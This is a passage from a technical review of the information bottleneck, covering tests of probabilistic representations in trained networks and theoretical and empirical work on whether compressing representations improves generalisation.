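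In an earlier experiment, researchers trained an artificial network to combine two sensory cues, froze it, and connected it to a larger network that received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen network represented its uncertainty. But Kalburge and Lengyel show that the larger network does equally well when the frozen network is replaced with a "copycat" that passes on the first two cues unchanged.

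Their alternative, the functional information bottleneck, uses two probes on the same hidden layer, one to recover the posterior and one to reconstruct the input. If the representation is probabilistic, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. They also consider a weaker standard, under which the layer may keep other information as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior.

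They applied the test to networks trained on three tasks with known posteriors: combining two cues about one quantity, estimating the sum of two quantities, and tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. In the first two tasks, the posterior was fairly easy to recover, but the input was usually as easy to reconstruct as it was from a copycat network. The networks had changed the format of their input without discarding much of it. One exception was a network tested on unfamiliar signal strengths, which compressed its input but also lost information about its uncertainty.

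The tracking networks discarded more information, especially about older measurements, but much less than an optimal filter would. Their posteriors were harder to recover than those of the optimal filter or of a copycat that stored only recent measurements. Reducing the hidden layer from 13 neurons to 5 did not produce a minimal representation either.

The training loss may explain part of this result. Kalburge and Lengyel trained the networks to minimise squared error, which requires only the mean of the posterior. Training therefore did not directly reward the networks for representing the rest of the posterior, and it did not penalise them for keeping the input.

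## Whether discarding information improves generalisation

Trained encoders often keep information that their tasks do not need. A head trained on unlimited labelled data could ignore this surplus, but one trained on a limited sample may use it to memorise training labels. Advocates of compression therefore expect compression to reduce the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data from the training distribution and its error on the training data. This gap excludes error on data from changed distributions, which expose spurious features.

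### The argument for compression

The argument has three steps:

1. A head that sees fewer distinct values of Z has fewer quantities to estimate, so it has less room to fit accidents of the sample.
2. A representation with low I(X;Z) makes few distinctions between inputs.
3. A representation with low I(X;Z) therefore has a small generalisation gap.

The first step holds if the encoder is fixed in advance. Suppose Z takes k values and the label is binary, so that 2^k classifiers are possible on top of Z. By a standard result for finite sets of classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ none of them has a gap larger than

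√((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. Take the running example with n = 4,096 and δ = 0.05. For the posterior, which has four values, the gap is at most 2.8 percentage points, and for A, which has eight, it is at most 3.4. The full input has 524,288 values, and the formula then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The second step replaces k with a quantity in bits. If Z is a function of the input and its k values are equally likely, then I(X;Z) = log₂ k. Substituting k = 2^I(X;Z) gives, apart from a constant, a bound that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019. Removing one bit from the representation lowers this bound about as much as doubling the training set. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, point out that the original proof was incomplete and that the conjecture fails when the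 encoder learns from the same data as the head.

### Few bits can still mean many distinctions

The values of a representation are rarely equally likely. Suppose Z takes one value 98% of the time and otherwise takes one of 2^50 equally likely values. Its entropy is 1.14 bits. But if each rare value has its own arbitrary binary label, a head can only guess the labels of rare values that were not in its training set, so it errs on about 1% of new inputs until the training set approaches 2^50 examples.

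*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) proves that, for a fixed representation with entropy H and a binary label, about 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples are enough to keep the generalisation gap below ε. Lowering the entropy reduces this number exponentially, as the argument for compression suggests, but the number also grows exponentially with 1/ε. This growth is unavoidable for some distributions, where learning to within an error of ε takes at least 2^((H − 1)/ε) examples. With 2 bits of entropy and a target error of 1%, that is 2^100 examples.

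An earlier result is often cited in support of compression. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, studied what happens when someone applies the bottleneck method to a sample and uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. If Z has k values and its encoder is fixed, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimate of I(Z;Y), in nats, is at most

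(3k + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n),

plus a small term that shrinks as 1/n. The number of possible inputs does not appear, so the estimate can be reliable even when the sample is far too small to estimate the joint distribution of X and Y. A second bound covers encoders chosen with the help of the sample. It depends on how much p(z|x) varies between inputs, and it falls to zero when Z ignores the input.

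These bounds support the first step of the argument more than the second, because the main bound depends on the number of values the representation can take, not on I(X;Z). They also limit errors in estimating information, not classification errors, and they are loose. For a representation with four values and 4,096 examples, the formula allows an error of 2.7 nats, although information about a binary label cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Reducing the allowed error to 0.1 nats would take about 11 million examples.

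*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2024) finds a similar weakness in a 2018 bound on the generalisation gap that does contain I(X;Z). Another term in that bound grows with the number of values Z can take, and it dominates in realistic settings.

### When the encoder learns from the same data

All of these guarantees for a fixed encoder fail if the encoder can memorise the training labels. In the running example, an encoder could output the training label for every input in the training set and 0 for every other input. The 4,096 training examples cover less than 0.8% of the possible inputs, so Z is almost always 0 and I(X;Z) is only about 0.04 bits. A head that repeats Z makes almost no training errors but is wrong on about half of new inputs. Z takes only two values, yet the generalisation gap is nearly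 as large as it can be. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that compression of the input cannot by itself explain why deep networks generalise, since these networks learn their features from the training data.

Kawaguchi and colleagues address this in two stages. They first prove a bound for encoders that are independent of the training data, such as an encoder trained on a different dataset. Its main term is proportional to

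√(I(X;Z|Y) / n).

This improves on the conjecture because the bound contains the information itself instead of 2 raised to that power, and because it counts only the remainder I(X;Z|Y), so information about the label does not increase the bound. The proof considers a "typical set" of values that Z takes with high probability. This set has roughly 2^I(X;Z|Y) members, and the bound uses the logarithm of that number.

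The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the bound's other factors can depend on the representation. Suppose Z consists of the 16 random bits in U, and the head memorises the label of each string in the training set. With 4,096 examples, the square root of 16 ln 2/4,096 is about 0.05, but the actual gap is about 0.48, so the other factors must account for the difference. In general, when the values of Z are equally likely, a head can memorise labels until n is comparable to 2^I(X;Z), so any bound that covers every head must still depend exponentially on I(X;Z).

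The second stage covers encoders that learn from the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues add a term for the information that the learned encoder φ contains about its training data, which makes the main term proportional to

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ; training data)) / n).

For the memorising encoder above, the added term is over 18,000 bits, or more than four bits per training example, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The bound applies to every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value. A later layer usually contains less information about the input, but the encoder up to that layer contains more information about the training data.

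At the output layer, only information about the training data remains, and the bound resembles an older kind that uses the information in the weights. If W stands for all the trained weights, the gap is at most about

√(I(W; training data) ln 2 / 2n).

This approach is based on the idea that a model cannot overfit a sample that had little influence on its weights, and it does not require compressed representations. It measures that influence by I(W; training data), the mutual information between the weights W and the training data, which can be infinite when training is deterministic. A later version pools the training data with an equal number of unused examples and measures how much information the weights contain about which examples were used.

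Kawaguchi and colleagues tested how well these quantities predict the gap in log loss for 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, batch size, regularisation and training sample.

| Estimated quantity | Rank correlation with the gap | Linear correlation with the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;Z given Y), lowest value over layers | 0.70 | 0.71 |
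| Information in all the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| I(X;Z given Y) plus the encoder term, lowest value over layers | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The combined quantity has the highest rank correlation with the generalisation gap, but it is only 0.01 above the average of I(X;Z). A separate test used 216 small networks, with one estimate of I(X;Z) held roughly constant. The encoder term alone had a correlation of 0.02 with the gap. Adding it to a second estimate of I(X;Z|Y) raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.41. In these experiments, networks whose representations held less information tended to have smaller gaps. But the information estimates depend on noise added for the analysis, and a correlation across training settings does not establish that compression reduced the gap.

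### Description length in place of mutual information

Sefidgaran and colleagues object that mutual information does not measure how simple a model is. Their example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 when the number exceeds a learned threshold. If the true labels also follow a threshold and are balanced, a well-trained classifier's prediction contains 1 bit of information about the input, regardless of the number of training examples. A generalisation bound that counts this information separately for each prediction therefore does not shrink as the training set grows.

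Describing all the predictions together takes far fewer bits than describing them one at a time. If 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 test inputs are sorted by size, a threshold can label them in only 2,001 ways, so 11 bits can specify all 2,000 predictions. Describing them separately takes 2,000 bits. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that the expected generalisation gap is at most √(2R/n), where R is the length of the joint description in nats and n is the number of training inputs. The bound is about 12 percentage points with 11 bits and exceeds 100% with 2,000. This example contradicts the idea that bits per input measure how much a model has to learn, because a threshold classifier can use as many bits per input as a complicated rule with balanced predictions while having only one quantity to estimate.

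They extend the approach to representations. For a task with K classes, their bound on the expected gap, for any head, is

2√((2D + K + 2) / n).

D is the divergence between the joint distribution of the representations of n training and n test inputs and a reference distribution. The reference must assign the same probability when two examples with the same label swap representations, so it cannot reveal which examples the encoder was trained on. The memorising encoder treats training and test inputs differently, so its D is large.

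But an encoder that has memorised nothing can also have a large D. If the encoder is deterministic and its output varies within a class, the reference has to spread its probability over all the ways of rearranging the outputs within that class. In the running example, this makes D at least about 3.2 bits per training example for the posterior η(X), and the bound exceeds 400%. The theorem lets us substitute a simpler encoder, but it then adds the difference between the two gaps, which is usually unknown. The criticism of mutual information still holds, but this replacement for it does not give a useful guarantee for noisy labels.

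On CIFAR-10, Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced the fixed reference distribution of the variational bottleneck with several learned distributions for each class. Performance on new images improved by about 2.5%. As with Fischer's class-specific references, the experiment shows that the form of the penalty matters, but it does not test whether keeping less information improves generalisation.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches through the number of bits needed to describe the weights. The encoder is a function of its weights, so the information it carries about the training data cannot exceed the average length of that description. A network whose weights have a short description therefore has a small encoder term in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues.

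Since nobody knows the shortest description of a network's weights, Yang and colleagues use a substitute called prequential regret:

1. Divide the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size.
2. Train on the blocks so far, and record the network's log loss on the next block before training on it.
3. Add up these losses, starting with a uniform guess for the first block.
4. Subtract the fully trained network's log loss on all the training data.

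Under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights. Among 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a rank correlation of 0.88 and a linear correlation of 0.92 with the gap in log loss, higher than those of any quantity that Kawaguchi and colleagues had tested on a matching set of networks. The linear correlation was also above 0.9 on CIFAR-100.

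The measure succeeds partly because it resembles the generalisation gap. Each block is new to the network when it is scored, so the regret compares losses on unseen examples with losses on training examples, much as the gap does. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the test error, but for deterministic training it never rules out a test error of 100%. Their proof includes the information needed to describe which examples were in the training set. Suppose a network makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong. The probability that a random split would put all the errors in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits. The guarantee excludes only outcomes less likely than this.

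### Distinctions that the head can use

Dubois and colleagues give another reason to question the link between information and generalisation, which is that a head can overfit only to distinctions it can use. Suppose the available heads can only threshold the first of two coordinates. The second coordinate could then identify every training image, greatly increasing I(X;Z), without affecting the generalisation gap. Invertible networks, which discard nothing, can also perform well, so a low I(X;Z) is not necessary for good generalisation.

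Dubois and colleagues define sufficiency and minimality relative to a family V of heads, such as all linear classifiers. The information that V can extract from Z about the label is

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest average log loss of any head in V).

A representation is V-sufficient if no other representation has a higher I_V(Z→Y). This is stricter than ordinary sufficiency when the heads are limited, because the information must be in a form they can use.

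To define minimality, they take inputs that share a label and assign them arbitrary new labels. A head in V that can predict the new labels from Z can distinguish inputs with the same original label, and could use this to memorise. Among V-sufficient representations, the V-minimal ones minimise the information that heads in V can extract about the new labels, averaged over all such labellings. When V contains every possible head and the label is a function of the input, the definition reduces to ordinary minimal sufficiency.

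Like the independence test for minimality, their main theorem assumes that the label is a function of the input, so it does not carry over to noisy labels. Under this assumption, if Z is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every head in V with the lowest training loss also achieves the lowest possible expected loss on new data. This is because no head in V can treat two inputs with the same label differently, so it cannot do well on the training examples of a class and badly on new ones. The theorem repairs the second step of the argument by counting only distinctions that heads in V can use.

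The theorem describes the true distribution, but training has to use a sample. The practical method assigns random labels within each class and trains extra heads to predict them, while training the encoder to make the labels unpredictable. In one demonstration, Dubois and colleagues trained encoders on 200 handwritten digits to separate odd from even numbers. They then searched for a head that did well on the training images but badly on test images, and found one for an ordinary encoder but not for one trained with their method. This demonstration concerns the worst case, since ordinary training might never choose that head. Across 562 networks, they also found that V-minimality correlated strongly with generalisation.

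### Stored noise and expressed noise

A model can memorise all of its training labels and still predict well. Nikolaou separates the label noise that a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Storage is the information that the trained weights W have about the training labels once the training inputs are known. If a model reproduces every training label, its weights determine all of them, so storage equals the entropy of the labels given the inputs:

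I(W; training labels | training inputs) = n H(Y|X).

In the running example with 4,096 training points, this is about 2,439 bits for any model that fits the data perfectly. Bounds based on the information in the weights cannot distinguish between such models. With 2,439 bits, the earlier formula for weights gives a bound of at least 45 percentage points, whether the model is good or bad.

Nikolaou's second quantity, expressed information, is the entropy of a model's prediction on a given input when training is repeated on fresh samples. It is zero if every training sample leads to the same prediction. The table compares the five learners mentioned earlier, which all fit nearly every noisy training label. Excess risk is the error rate on new data minus the optimal error rate of 15%.

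| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorise and smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The first learner, which Nikolaou constructed for the purpose, keeps a table of the training examples. For an input in the table it returns the stored label, and for any other input it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of A. About 512 examples take part in each vote, so a few wrong labels do not change the result. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of a single training example. Even if that example has the same value of A, its label differs from the new input's label 25% of the time, which is 10 percentage points above the optimal error rate.

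Nikolaou proves that expressed information and a bias term together bound the excess risk from above and below. The bias term is needed because a model that always predicts 0 has no expressed information about its training sample but still performs badly.

These results weaken the practical case for compression. All five learners retain enough information to distinguish almost all of their training examples, yet one of them is nearly optimal, so a model can predict well without discarding this information. The generalisation gap is also a poor guide to how well these learners predict. The best learner has a gap of about 15 percentage points only because it fits label noise that no model can predict on new data.

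Expressed information can also help choose between models without held-out labels. Nikolaou trained each candidate on two separate halves of the data and compared the predictions. On 15 real datasets with label noise, the selected model's shortfall relative to the best candidate was 60% smaller than with ordinary holdout validation. The method can fail when some candidates underfit, or when the noise affects one class more than another.

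### Compression and accuracy in binary networks

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) tested directly whether compressed representations perform better. They used networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, which keeps I(X;Z) finite, and concentrated on narrow layers, where I(X;Z) is easier to estimate. With 10,000 test images, the frequencies of the output patterns give a reliable estimate for up to about ten neurons. In wider layers, nearly every image can have its own pattern, and the estimate then approaches log₂ 10,000 regardless of the true value.

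Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, training 375 networks in total. The datasets were the 12-bit task of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture and in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After 3,000 epochs of training, they calculated the rank correlation between I(X;Z) and accuracy on held-out data. A negative value means that networks with more compressed representations tended to be more accurate.

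| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layers of 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass, with a narrow middle layer | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected, last hidden layers of 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons | −0.36 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck, with a narrow layer near the end | 0.86 |
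| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with narrower later layers | 0.49 |

The sign of the correlation changes between architectures on all three image datasets. It can also change between datasets, since all four layers of the network for the 12-bit task had positive correlations, although two of them were too wide for reliable estimates. Of the 19 correlations in the study, 12 were significantly positive, four were significantly negative and three were not significant, so compression was associated with lower accuracy more often than higher.

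Some of the positive values arose because the narrowest networks had to lose information about the label. The hourglass and bottleneck networks had a layer of 2 to 10 neurons, and two binary neurons can produce only four patterns, too few to separate ten classes. Losing information about the label lowers I(X;Z), just as discarding irrelevant details does.

In the fully connected network on MNIST, stronger weight decay raised I(X;Z) and lowered accuracy, so the two were negatively correlated. In a small network on FashionMNIST, both first rose and then fell as weight decay increased, so the correlation was positive. The sign can therefore depend on which strengths of weight decay an experimenter tries.

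The study measures accuracy on held-out data, not the generalisation gap. A network that has lost information about the label may have a small gap because it performs badly on both training and new data. The positive correlations do not refute the claim that compression reduces the gap, but they are evidence against using low I(X;Z) as a sign of a better model.
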